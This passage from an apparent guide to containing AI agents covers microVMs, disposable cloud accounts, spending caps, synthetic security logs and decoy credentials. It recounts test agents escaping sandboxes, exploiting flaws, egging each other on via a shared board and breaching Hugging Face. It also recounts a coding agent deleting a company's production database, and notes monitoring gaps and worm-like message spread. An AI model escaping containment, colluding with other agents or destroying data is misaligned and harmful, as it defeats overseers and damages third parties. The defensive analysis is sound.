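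Much of the record supports this view. The message board did not depend on a software flaw, the credential was shared by design, and the leftover key and the publicly known kernel flaw were maintenance failures. If Artifactory had been a mirror filled in advance, with no internet connection, an agent that took it over could not have used it to reach the internet, even if the agent had exploited a flaw that nobody knew about.

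But the environment doesn't explain everything. The agents discovered several unknown flaws in Artifactory, and found another way out within two days of the rebuild. They then broke into Hugging Face's production system, which had no part in the design of OpenAI's sandbox. The model also mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests, yet an internal model trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage. Ptacek could still be right about the first escape, but we can't tell from the record, because the agents behind the attack ran on much newer models. Horatau's account seems better. He calls most of what happened a joint property of the model and its environment.

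A well-designed sandbox may also be harder to build than these critics imply. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company Trail of Bits on a test in which GPT 5.6-Cyber repeatedly escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. The tester concluded that such a machine exposes too much code to attack, and that adding a display exposes even more. This favors a stripped-down microVM, though it doesn't show that a microVM would contain the agent. The test also suggests that a boundary that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

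Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that putting agents on separate machines does not isolate them if they can still read one another's messages. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package store, and the instructions changed what other agents did. Green asks what would happen if the store were email, Slack or shared documents, and the agents were personal assistants belonging to different people. A message that took over one assistant could make it send the same message to the next, spreading like a computer worm without any assistant having to escape its isolation. He says OpenAI has shown that models will pass on messages of this kind, although he has not seen one spreading in the wild.

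The incident gives this argument some support. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and went ahead. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for several hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in.

Still, these agents were taking the same test and had the same goal, so most of them were getting help from the board with something they were already trying to do, and were not victims of a hostile message. A few refused to take part after reading the board. Assistants that belong to different people would have less in common, and a message would have to do more to redirect them.

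How far Green's argument applies also depends on whether an agent needs the channel. OpenAI's agents had to install packages, but they didn't need to leave anything for other agents to read, so a test sandbox can remove that ability with little loss. An assistant that answers its owner's email has to read messages from strangers, so no sandbox will solve the problem once it is deployed. His argument is therefore a stronger objection to relying on isolation after testing than to using it during testing.

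Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the "common failure" in the 2026 incidents "was that they weren't being monitored." He said OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Better containment would not have fixed all of these equally.

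This fits AISI, which had no monitoring designed for its tests and learned of the problem from a general alarm about network traffic. It also fits Anthropic, which Willison reports found its three incidents, the earliest from April, only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement in July. Martin is half right about OpenAI. The monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running, but a network monitor raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing. They knew this two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face and decided not to stop. More monitoring would have given them more warnings, which they might also have dismissed.

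Monitoring also can't replace isolation, because it detects an action only once the agent has started it. In July, 26 minutes was enough to leak and share a company's credentials. But isolation can make monitoring much easier. The firewall assistant has three permitted destinations, so an attempt to contact a fourth is either a mistake in the list or something an engineer should look at straight away. The company could have the gateway pause the assistant automatically whenever this happens. On a network with open internet access, the same attempt would be one of thousands of ordinary connections, and nobody would have reason to notice it.

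## Disposable cloud accounts and short-lived credentials

Cloud providers accept a valid key from any machine that can reach them. If the firewall assistant's test firewall and log store are rented services, the assistant needs a key to use them. Even if the assistant can't escape its microVM, the provider will delete a database when it receives a deletion request with a valid key. The microVM can't prevent this because the database is outside it.

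Keeping the key in a vault, as Anthropic does, stops the agent from copying it. The proxy still uses the key for every request it lets through, so the key's permissions matter as much as its location. An environment whose key also works on production is not a sandbox, because the agent's requests can still affect production through the proxy.

In September 2026 Railway, a software hosting company, made disposable virtual machines for agents available on all its plans. According to Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026), a user can connect one to a private network to work with existing services and databases. If those databases are live, destroying the virtual machine won't restore anything the agent deleted from them.

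### What an account separates

A disposable account is a separate cloud account that a company creates for a test, with its own limits, and erases afterwards. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, treats each account as an isolation boundary. By default, nobody in one account has access to another, and anyone who wants to share something has to allow it explicitly. Smaller boundaries inside a shared account protect less:

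| Boundary | What it separates | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Role in a shared account | What each user or program may do | One mistake in the role's permissions can expose production |
| Private network in a shared account | Traffic between machines | A key can delete machines on a network it cannot send traffic to |
| Project in a shared account | Groups of resources | A key for the whole account works on every project |
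| Separate account | Users, resources and bills | Somebody connects the accounts or leaves another account's key within reach |

The main advantage of a separate account is that forgetting to restrict something is usually harmless. If the assistant has a role in the production account, an administrator has to make sure its permissions exclude every live database, including one that a colleague adds next month. If the assistant has its own account, it can't reach the new database unless somebody deliberately shares it.

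Cloud providers have different names for what AWS calls an account. In Google Cloud, turning off billing for a project stops every service in it, so a project is more like an AWS account than a folder inside one.

An account boundary does not control network traffic. AWS's *Account Structure* calls the arrangement of accounts "strictly a control plane concept", meaning it governs requests to manage resources but does not determine how the networks connect. A machine in a disposable account could have open internet access or a private link to the company's offices, so it still needs the same network restrictions as a microVM.

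### The permission ceiling

AWS customers can group their accounts into an organisation, which they run from a management account. They can then attach service control policies, which set the most that anyone in an account may do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies never grant a permission. An action needs approval from every level above the account and from the account's own policies. If C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of actions that those levels allow, and G is the set that the account's own policies grant, the agent can perform only the actions in

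C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ ∩ G

The limits apply even to the account's root user, its most powerful login. The company can therefore make the assistant a full administrator of its disposable account, and it still can't remove the limits.

AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* gives example policies from a new service that AWS is releasing to a limited number of customers. One policy stops users from closing their account, editing the roles that AWS uses to manage it, or taking it out of the organisation, which would free it from the organisation's limits.

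The assistant's permission ceiling should also include a list of permitted services. AWS's *SCP evaluation* shows a policy that allows only virtual machines, monitoring and the tools for managing organisations. This list blocks any service AWS introduces later, whereas a list of banned services would allow it until someone added it.

A region list limits which of the provider's data centres the account can use. This gives the clean-up software fewer places to search and makes it less likely that a machine keeps running unnoticed. AWS's example policy blocks most actions outside a few regions, but it exempts requests to AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running them. An agent could still run up a bill in a region that the policy otherwise closes, unless another rule blocks those requests.

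Service control policies also have gaps. They do not apply to the management account, so no agent should run there. They also don't restrict users from other organisations, so if the assistant changed a storage folder's settings to admit such a user, the policies that limit the assistant would not limit what that user did. Finally, they don't cover the special roles through which some AWS services act, so an agent might get a permitted service to do something the agent cannot do itself, which is again transitive access, but through the management interface instead of the network.

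### Keys that expire

A short-lived credential is a key that stops working after a set time, such as an hour. Software outside the sandbox issues one for a particular run and renews it until the run ends. If the key leaks, a thief can use it only until it expires.

According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who broke into Railway in October 2026 decrypted stored customer variables, the settings in which programs often keep their keys, for at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers learned of the intruder at 13:58 on 20 October, six and a half hours after the first exploit. A one-hour key stored before the attack would have expired long before anyone knew to revoke it, while a permanent key would have worked until its owner replaced it.

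Companies also lose track of permanent keys. Until November 2026, only the person who created a Railway workspace token could see or revoke it, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). If that person was on holiday, an administrator could not check that the token existed. Administrators can now see and revoke all workspace tokens.

Short-lived credentials do little to prevent fast mistakes, because an agent can delete a database within seconds of receiving a key. Expiry also doesn't stop anything the agent has already started, so a rented machine keeps running after the key that created it has expired. An agent with enough permission can use a one-hour key to create a permanent one, so the permission ceiling should deny the creation of new users and permanent keys.

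### Four hours and $50

The company now gives the firewall assistant a disposable account from 09:00 to 13:00 to search invented logs and adjust the test firewall. The account has a $50 spending limit.

AWS offers software called Innovation Sandbox, which lends cloud accounts from a pool. AWS's *Concepts and definitions* calls each loan a lease. An administrator must first create the accounts, and can then set a maximum budget and number of hours for every lease. According to AWS's *Architecture overview*, service control policies block services that are sensitive, expensive or difficult to clean up.

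The time limit is easier to enforce than the budget. Suppose that at 10:00 the assistant writes a faulty script that starts 100 machines at $3 an hour each. The run would pass its $50 budget in about ten minutes. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. If the last update was at 09:00, the next may not arrive until 17:00, when the machines would have cost $2,100. Deleting the account's resources when the time limit ends at 13:00 would stop the cost at $900, four hours before the alert but still at 18 times the budget.

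A forecast alert would not help, because AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast. AWS can also stop machines automatically when spending crosses a threshold, but it acts on the same delayed data. If the machines belong to a group that AWS keeps at a fixed size, AWS starts replacements.

The providers have recently introduced spending limits that do more than send an alert. AWS's new spend limit pauses a project and stops all its resources when monthly costs reach a set amount, which must be at least $20. AWS recommends it for experiments and sandboxes but does not say how quickly the pause takes effect. The limit's optional early controls act four to seven days before a project would reach its limit, so they suit gradual overspending better than a four-hour run. A project owner can remove the limit at any time, so the agent must not have the owner's permissions.

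Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that covers one service in one project. Only four services are eligible, and ordinary virtual machines are not among them, so the cap would not stop the 100 machines. Google warns that enforcement is not instantaneous and that customers pay for any spending over the cap. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for Google's AI models, and mentions a developer who reported $200 of charges in 20 minutes. At that rate, ten minutes would add $100, twice the assistant's budget.

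Google also documents a way to turn off a project's billing automatically, which stops every service in the project. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* says this method also depends on delayed cost notices and does not guarantee that spending stays within the budget. On 1 December 2026, AWS announced spending limits for Bedrock and a preview of Greenlight, a service that holds agents to rules their company sets (Faisal, 2026, *AWS re:Invent*).

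A more dependable method is to make it impossible for the account to spend the money that fast. If r is the highest hourly cost that the account's rules allow, and T is the number of hours until everything in it has stopped, then

maximum cost = r × T

With an extra hour for deletion, T is 5, so r can be at most $10. AWS customers can guard against excessive use with service quotas, which limit how much of each resource an account can have. A quota of three machines at $3 an hour each would cap the cost at $9 × 5 = $45. The company would also have to block larger machines and requests for a higher quota. Some charges, such as the price of a domain name or a fee for each request, do not accumulate by the hour, so the company should block those purchases or limit their number.

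The assistant can still do harm in its four hours. It can wipe the test firewall and destroy the invented logs, which the company has declared expendable. If the network has a route to the internet, it can also attack other people's systems or publish a real log file that an engineer copied in. The $50 limit may not include the cost of the model, because the harness runs outside the account and another supplier may charge for each call.

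### Deletion and leftovers

Deletion destroys evidence as well as resources, so the company has to save the account's activity log first. It is safest to copy entries throughout the run to a separate account where the assistant doesn't have permission to change them. Innovation Sandbox can also freeze an account before its lease ends. The user then loses access, but managers can still inspect the account, according to AWS's *Administrator Guide*.

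When the lease ends, clean-up software called AWS Nuke deletes the account's contents. An administrator can require it to succeed several times, with a wait between passes, before the account counts as clean. Repeated passes help because automatic scaling or a scheduled job might recreate something after the first one. If clean-up keeps failing, the account goes into quarantine until an administrator deals with it. AWS warns that quarantined accounts may still contain resources that cost money. co-cddo's *Lease Lifecycle* (2026), documentation from the UK government, describes the same sequence of scheduled checks, termination and automated clean-up.

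Innovation Sandbox cleans used accounts and returns them to the pool, which is easier than making new ones but more error-prone. Clean-up often fails because it tries to delete resources created by the organisation's own security services. The standard fix is to configure AWS Nuke to skip those types of resource. But if the filter exempts a whole type, anything of that type that an agent created also survives, and the next agent to lease the account might find it. In a similar case, OpenAI's agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. A company testing capable agents should check resources of the exempt types by hand or close each account after one use.

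Even AWS's own cost controls can leave behind resources that incur charges. When its spend limit removes an expensive virtual machine early, AWS keeps a copy of each disk and charges a small amount to store it. The spend limit can also stop an expensive database, but the database restarts automatically after seven days. Billing data is delayed but still useful for checking that nothing remains. If an account that should be empty still shows new charges two days later, something in it is probably still running.

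Deleting the account doesn't undo effects outside it. The company can't recall an email or a copied file, and any damage to someone else's server remains. If the assistant found a password for another system, that password still works, so somebody has to change it. The company also still has to pay the account's bill.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In the nine-second incident that Mallett describes, Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database on Railway. The date in the AI Incident Database is 24 April 2026.

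The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours later, when he did not know whether the data would be recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery. They agree on how the deletion happened but not on what Railway's tokens and backups could do.

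| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Routine work in staging; the agent decided to fix a credential problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) | Nobody told the agent to delete a database |
| Token | In an unrelated file; Crane had made it to manage web domains | A long-lived token on the user's machine, with access to the whole account |
| Narrower tokens | Did not exist | Existed for a workspace, project or environment, but the choice was not obvious |
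| Deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the programming interface; the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it |
| Backups | Went with the volume; the newest usable one was three months old | Only looked unavailable; Railway also keeps separate off-site copies |
| Data | Three months of reservations gone | All recovered |

Crane's description of the harm was accurate when he wrote it. On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in. Some later summaries still describe the harm as it stood before the data was restored, such as OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*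 (2026), which records "significant data loss".

The reason for the deletion is less certain. The agent's explanation to Crane was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation fits the events, but, as in the Replit case, it came from the model that had just made the mistake.

Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface. This would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to reverse, though the rental firms would still have lost service until somebody noticed and undid it. A spending cap would not have stopped the deletion, since deleting a database costs almost nothing. A list of approved network addresses probably wouldn't have helped either, because customers manage staging and production through the same Railway address.

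A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, although Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed". A token limited to staging would have protected production. But Crane wanted to manage domains for the company's services, and if those services were live, the token needed access to production. The project tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited by where they work, and he mentions no way to restrict one to changing domains. A token for the production environment alone could therefore probably still have deleted the volume. Crane was wrong that every token had full power, but he had good reason to ask for limits on what each token can do.

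An expiring token would probably have prevented the deletion, unless Crane had created the token shortly before. A permission ceiling that barred automated credentials from deleting production volumes would probably have prevented it too. Railway had a feature called Guardrails that let administrators disable certain actions, but its two policies covered only public web addresses and public network connections.

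Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it. This claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. The new connection also wouldn't have helped while the old token was still on the disk, since the agent could have called the API directly, as it did.

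The surest control would have been to keep every production credential out of the agent's reach. PocketOS could have given the agent a separate staging account and a machine containing only the files for its task, after searching those files for keys. The separate account would not have been enough, because the domain token would have worked from any machine. But if PocketOS had also kept that token in a vault the agent could not access, the agent could have deleted only a staging volume, even if it guessed wrong about which volume belonged to staging.

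## Synthetic data and synthetic logs

The firewall assistant needs logs to read as well as a disposable account to work in. Real security logs contain confidential details, so an environment that held them would no longer be a sandbox. This rules out copying last month's logs from production, even though that would be the quickest way to get some.

### Real, masked and invented records

Synthetic data consists of invented records that imitate real ones but describe no real person or event. People also use the term for real data with identifying details removed or changed, which can still reveal a good deal about the people or events it describes.

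| Kind of test data | How a company makes it | What it can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled production data | Keeps a small share of the real records | Everything in the records it keeps |
| Masked data | Replaces names, addresses and similar values with substitutes | Values the masking missed, and people's habits |
| Anonymised data | Removes or blurs details until, in principle, nobody can identify a person | A person whose remaining details match another source |
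| Output of a generator trained on real records | Trains a model on production data and draws new records from it | Records the model memorised, and whose records it learned from |
| Records built from invented facts | Makes up the staff, machines and events | Real details that a designer copied in |

Sampling reduces the number of secrets but doesn't disguise the ones that remain. If one log line in 10,000 contains a password, a 1% sample of five million lines still includes about five passwords.

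*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) describes masking in enough detail to show where it can go wrong. The team wanted to publish logs from a fictional company on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A language model checked five random values from each column of every table and flagged columns that appeared to hold personal information. Further prompts checked the flagged columns, and experts reviewed the list. Software then replaced each internet address, email address and similar value with a random one in the same format, and a model invented substitutes for the rest, such as "Javier" for "John". The same original always got the same substitute, so a search that linked two tables by an address still worked.

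A sample of five values is enough to recognise a column of email addresses, but it is a poor way to check free text for personal information. If one error message in 1,000 includes somebody's name, a sample of five will miss it 99.5% of the time. This matters much more when the data comes from a real company than from a fictional one. Replacing each person's name with the same substitute throughout the logs also preserves their habits. If only one administrator logs in at 3 a.m. every Sunday, a colleague will recognise her even though her name has been changed.

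Heavier anonymisation makes logs less useful. *Introducing EvidenceForge*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, says that two well-known public log sets, LANL and OpTC, have lost so much detail that they are now generic descriptions of events.

### Why a trained generator can leak

The company could instead train a generator on its real logs and give the assistant only the output. *ReMIA* (2026) defines such a generator as a randomised function, Φ, that learns roughly how the real records X are distributed and then draws new records Y from what it has learned:

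Y = Φ(X)

Synthetic logs are useful because they are based on real logs, and they can leak details from those logs for the same reason. Suppose the real logs contain thousands of ordinary logins and one by a contractor who connected at midnight from a small town abroad. The generator has many examples of ordinary logins to generalize from, but only one of the contractor's, so it may reproduce that record almost exactly.

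Synthetic data can leak private information even if it contains no exact copy of a real record. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to work out whether it was in the generator's training data. *Risk In Context* (2025) describes some methods that compare how densely synthetic records cluster around that record with how densely records from a separate reference dataset do. Membership itself can be sensitive, for example if a company trained its generator only on accounts involved in past break-ins. Showing that an account was in the training data would then reveal that it was involved in a break-in.

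*ReMIA* describes a common check for leaks. Testers measure the distance from each training record to the nearest synthetic record, and do the same for an equal number of records left out of the generator's training. If the training records are closer in significantly more than 50% of the comparisons, the synthetic data is probably leaking information about them. But this check gives an average, and *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) warns that averages can greatly understate the worst case. If a generator copied the records of one employee out of 10,000, the average would barely change.

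### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. Let X and X′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. The generator is differentially private if, for every such X, X′ and S,

Pr[Φ(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Φ(X′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit set by ε fails.

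Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain employee's data was in the training set. After seeing the output, the attacker's confidence can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1, and 99.3% when it is 5. A supplier who advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore promised very little. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that re-identification will be impossible. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) are meant to help buyers judge such claims.

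The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether X and X′ differ by one person's data or by one log line. If they differ by one line, an employee with 50 lines gets much weaker protection. With ε = 0.1 per line, the limit for all her lines together is 50 × 0.1 = 5. The ε values of repeated releases from the same records add up in the same way.

Differential privacy does not guarantee the secrecy of facts that many records share. The company's internal address range and server names appear in nearly every employee's logs, so removing one person's data would not remove those details. The output could protect each employee's privacy and still give an attacker a map of the network. Differential privacy also does not guarantee realistic output, because the noise that hides individuals blurs rare events such as attacks.

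In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim (2025) clustered synthetic records to infer who was in the training data, and found measurable leakage even from generators trained with differential privacy. This can be consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

For the firewall assistant, the company can avoid the problem by never showing the generator a real record and instead inventing a staff list, a network and a month of events. Designers still have to avoid copying in real server names just because they are familiar. An invented internet address may belong to a real organisation, so it is safer to use the address ranges that internet standards reserve for documentation.

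### Three ways to make logs

Another advantage of synthetic logs is that engineers know which events are attacks, because they staged or invented them. Real logs have no reliable labels because, as *Maintainable Log Datasets for Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) points out, nobody can be sure that all the ordinary activity on a real network is harmless.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
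|---|---|---|
| Templates | Fast, cheap and repeatable | Contain only what somebody thought to describe |
| Recordings of staged activity | Real software writes the records | Slow, and hard to vary |
| Generation by a language model | Quickly covers new kinds of attack | Details can be wrong or contradict each other |

A template is a fixed log format in which software fills in details such as the time, account and address. EvidenceForge, the open-source tool from Cisco Talos, uses a more elaborate version of this method. A language model helps the user write a scenario, and an ordinary program turns it into logs in more than 20 formats within seconds or minutes. Writing the scenario typically costs pennies. The same scenario always produces the same logs, so a company can give two versions of an agent an identical test.

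To record synthetic logs, researchers build a small network, simulate its users and attack it. The Austrian Institute of Technology's *AIT Log Data Set V2.0* comes from eight such networks, each with a mail server, a file share and a firewall. Simulated users worked on each network for four to six days, during which the researchers launched a multi-step attack. They deliberately made one step, the theft of data, difficult for detectors. According to *DeepChronos* (2026), the theft starts near the beginning, so a detector trained on the first days as examples of normal activity will learn from records that include the theft.

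Recording logs takes a lot of work. In *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs*, Niloy, Ryan and colleagues (2026) took just over a year to record 870 sessions of 20 minutes each (290 hours in total), which produced about 2.3 million events. In the 70 attack sessions, one researcher played the attacker and another the victim. The team used live malware, so they had to isolate the laboratory, and they had to remove personal information from the web addresses in the browser logs. The attacks followed a common timetable, from the first intrusion at minute 0 to the final damage at minute 18. A detector trained on these sessions might learn the timetable as well as the attacks.

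Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI-assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) compares ways of having a model write logs. In the first, researchers gave a model a description of an attack and a series of prompts. In the second, one agent wrote the logs, another criticised them and a third suggested improvements. This produced many more of the expected records, but process paths, command-line arguments and service names still differed noticeably from those in real logs. Microsoft also tried reinforcement learning, which looked promising but needed far more labelled examples.

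Microsoft's main measure was recall, the share of expected records for which the model produced a match. Recall does not fall when a model adds records that no real system would write. Another model judged the matches and accepted a program name in place of its full path. High recall therefore shows that the model can generate most of the records an attack should leave, but not that an analyst would mistake the output for a real log. Microsoft recommends generated logs for early design and testing, alongside laboratory recordings.

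*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) combines two of the methods. An ordinary program decides everything that happens in a simulated company, and language models write only the prose, such as chat messages. A model working alone might put the same incident at 3 a.m. in a chat thread and at 9 a.m. in a support ticket, but here both texts get the time from the program.

Synthetic logs can also accidentally reveal the answer. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) reports that an early version of its dataset contained the correct label when the model analysed it, which invalidated the results. Flynt's logs include a subtler hint. When an employee moves stolen files out of the company, the record includes the day the copying began. Flynt deliberately added this field to link the steps, but an ordinary file server would not record it.

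### What must agree across records

Suppose an invented employee, Mara, works from home and opens a file on the company's server. Her laptop looks up the company's address, the firewall records a connection, the remote-access service records her login, and the file server records the file. The assistant can follow this trail only if the records agree:

| What must agree | In Mara's case | A typical fault |
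|---|---|---|
| Identities | Her account, laptop and home address match in every log | Each log invents its own address for her |
| Clocks | If the firewall's clock runs two seconds slow, it does so in every record | The file opens before she logs in |
| Sessions | One session number links her login, activity and logout | The session ends twice, or never starts |
| Causes | The address lookup comes before the connection | The connection has no lookup before it |
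| Visibility | The firewall records only traffic that passes through it | It also records traffic between two desks in the same office |
| Background | Other staff are working, and some mistype their passwords | The network is silent except for the attacker |

Cisco Talos blames most inconsistencies on generators that write each log separately. EvidenceForge first creates a single event with one time, account and session number, then uses those details in every log. It also adds the events that must happen first, such as the address lookup.

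Background activity needs realistic timing. People work in bursts, so EvidenceForge uses a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. In its usual form, the expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the normal rate and the sum covers every earlier event, at times tᵢ. Each event raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at a speed set by β. If α/β is 0.5, each event causes half of another on average, and a burst averages two events. EvidenceForge also adds Monday-morning login peaks, quiet weekends and harmless events that look suspicious.

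Synthetic logs need consistent links between records because investigators rely on them. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 70.1% of the attackers' actions that could be established from its full logs required at least two records. For example, one record might give the number of the process that created a file, while another shows which program had that number. If the numbers don't match, the agent cannot find the answer, and the test wrongly counts this as the agent's failure. If only the attack has a complete trail, the test overstates the agent's ability, because the agent can find the attack by looking for records that fit together. A capable model may also notice that the whole setting is artificial.

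### Benchmarks from simulated organisations

Wu and colleagues built ExCyTIn-Bench from the logs of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company that Microsoft uses to demonstrate its security products. They staged eight attacks, all based on real ones. The benchmark covers 57 types of log table, and its continuous record has 14.3 million rows over 44 days. Software linked the alerts from each attack to the accounts, machines and addresses named in them. A model then wrote questions that start from one alert and require the agent to search the logs for a detail of another. This produced 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set.

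A correct answer scores 1. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for intermediate findings, starting at 0.4 for the step just before the answer, then 0.16 for the one before that. The best model in the published comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Both models date from late 2025, and current models would probably do better.

These scores depend heavily on alerts that other security software has already produced. In a smaller experiment with the older GPT-4o, the score was 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. The grader also accepted an answer listing two internet addresses if one of them was right. This is reasonable for an assistant that advises an analyst, but the firewall assistant might block both addresses.

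APTInvestBench, from September 2026, tests whether an agent can prove what an attacker did. Its developers reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and produced 16.4 million synthetic records, partly with EvidenceForge's software. Across eleven models, agents found enough evidence to prove an average of 44.3% of the actions that the logs could establish, but their reports cited enough for only 25.0%. GPT-6 Astra found enough for 80.3% when it had all the logs.

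Wang and colleagues also removed the network logs, leaving agents with only the logs from individual machines. The share of actions that the agents' reports supported fell only slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs still contained the evidence. Newly supported actions made up for most of this loss in the overall share. The company should therefore test its assistant with the same log sources it will have in production.

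Harmless records also make the work harder. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the ExCyTIn attacks and other public logs to create 69 cases at three levels of noise. The best setup completed 39.6% of the 849 attack steps without an earlier failure. For short attacks, GPT-5.5 saw relevant evidence for every step in the clean logs but only 83% of steps in the raw logs.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

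Most synthetic logs contain far too many attacks. This makes an agent's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in production.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Let b be the base rate, the share of events that are malicious. Let s be the detector's sensitivity, the share of malicious events it flags, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events it flags. Then

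precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies this to a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, examining one million events.

| Malicious share | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 3.65% | 34,675 | 9,635 | 78% |
| 0.07% | 665 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

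The detector is equally good in every row. Some researchers balance attack and normal records, as in a training set described in *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026). That helps a model learn to tell them apart, but precision measured on such a set would be close to the figure in the first row. In Flynt's benchmark, 106 of the 2,904 records (3.65%) are malicious, while in APTInvestBench the share is below 0.07%. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a real security centre in which 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. Alerts are events that software has already flagged as suspicious, so the share among all events was presumably even lower.

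At the 0.01% attack rate, if the firewall assistant blocked an address for every alarm, it would make about 105 mistakes for each attacker it stopped. For half its alarms to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless events.

A small test can't establish a rate that low. The assistant would need to examine about 31,500 harmless events without a false alarm for the company to be 95% confident in that rate. Even that number is too low for synthetic logs, because events from the same few templates are not independent.

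The company can measure sensitivity on a set of logs containing many varied attacks, and the false-positive rate on a separate set that is almost entirely harmless. It can then calculate precision from these two rates and its own estimate of the base rate. But an agent's behaviour may change when it reads thousands of dull records in a row, so the last test should use a realistic mixture over a realistic length of time.

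A single accuracy score can hide this problem. Flynt tested ten models and found that, among those with equally accurate final verdicts, some flagged harmless activity at the first stage about 100 times as often as others. In one scenario, an attacker phoned an employee and then logged in to that employee's account. The weaker models detected the attack but blamed the victim. An assistant that could disable accounts might have locked out the wrong person.

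### Decoy credentials

Synthetic data can also help the company find out whether anything has left the sandbox. A decoy credential, or honeytoken, looks real but opens nothing, and it alerts its owner when somebody tries to use it.

Before each run, the company creates a new decoy key and puts it where an agent would look for keys, such as a settings file on the assistant's machine. The key appears to belong to an online service outside the sandbox. The company monitors that service, and the assistant has no permitted way to contact it. If anyone tries the key there, either the key has left the sandbox or the assistant has found a way out. Because each run has its own key, the company can also tell which run the key came from.

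*Plant Honeytokens* explains that nothing legitimate should trigger a decoy, so false alarms should be rare. A detector for rare events needs a low rate of false alarms. One exception to the rule about legitimate activity is security software that searches for exposed keys and tries them, so the company should tell its own security staff about the decoys.

Tracebit, which sells decoys, has worked out where they might have helped in the OpenAI incident. A different decoy in each group of containers could have shown which group an agent had compromised. Decoy logins for imitation package services on the internet could have shown which agent had escaped.

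A decoy key has to look real. Real keys often have a fixed length and fixed opening characters, so Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, built decoys from the character patterns of each key format. The company should not use a real key with a few harmless permissions to make a decoy more convincing, because the assistant could then access whatever the key unlocks.

Like other monitoring, decoys detect misbehaviour without preventing it. In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, the pseudonymous writer obormot adds that they work only where somebody has planted them. An agent could also go undetected if it leaked the invented logs without touching the key, or sent the key to someone who never tried it.

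The absence of an alert is therefore only weak evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a leak during a month of tests, and the decoys would reveal 60% of leaks. If no alert arrives, the chance that something leaked anyway is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%

These numbers are invented, but the company would need a very high detection rate to treat the absence of an alert as proof that the key didn't leak. The network gateway's record of outgoing traffic is a useful second check because it can show a transfer even if nobody uses the key.

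## Deliberately vulnerable test targets

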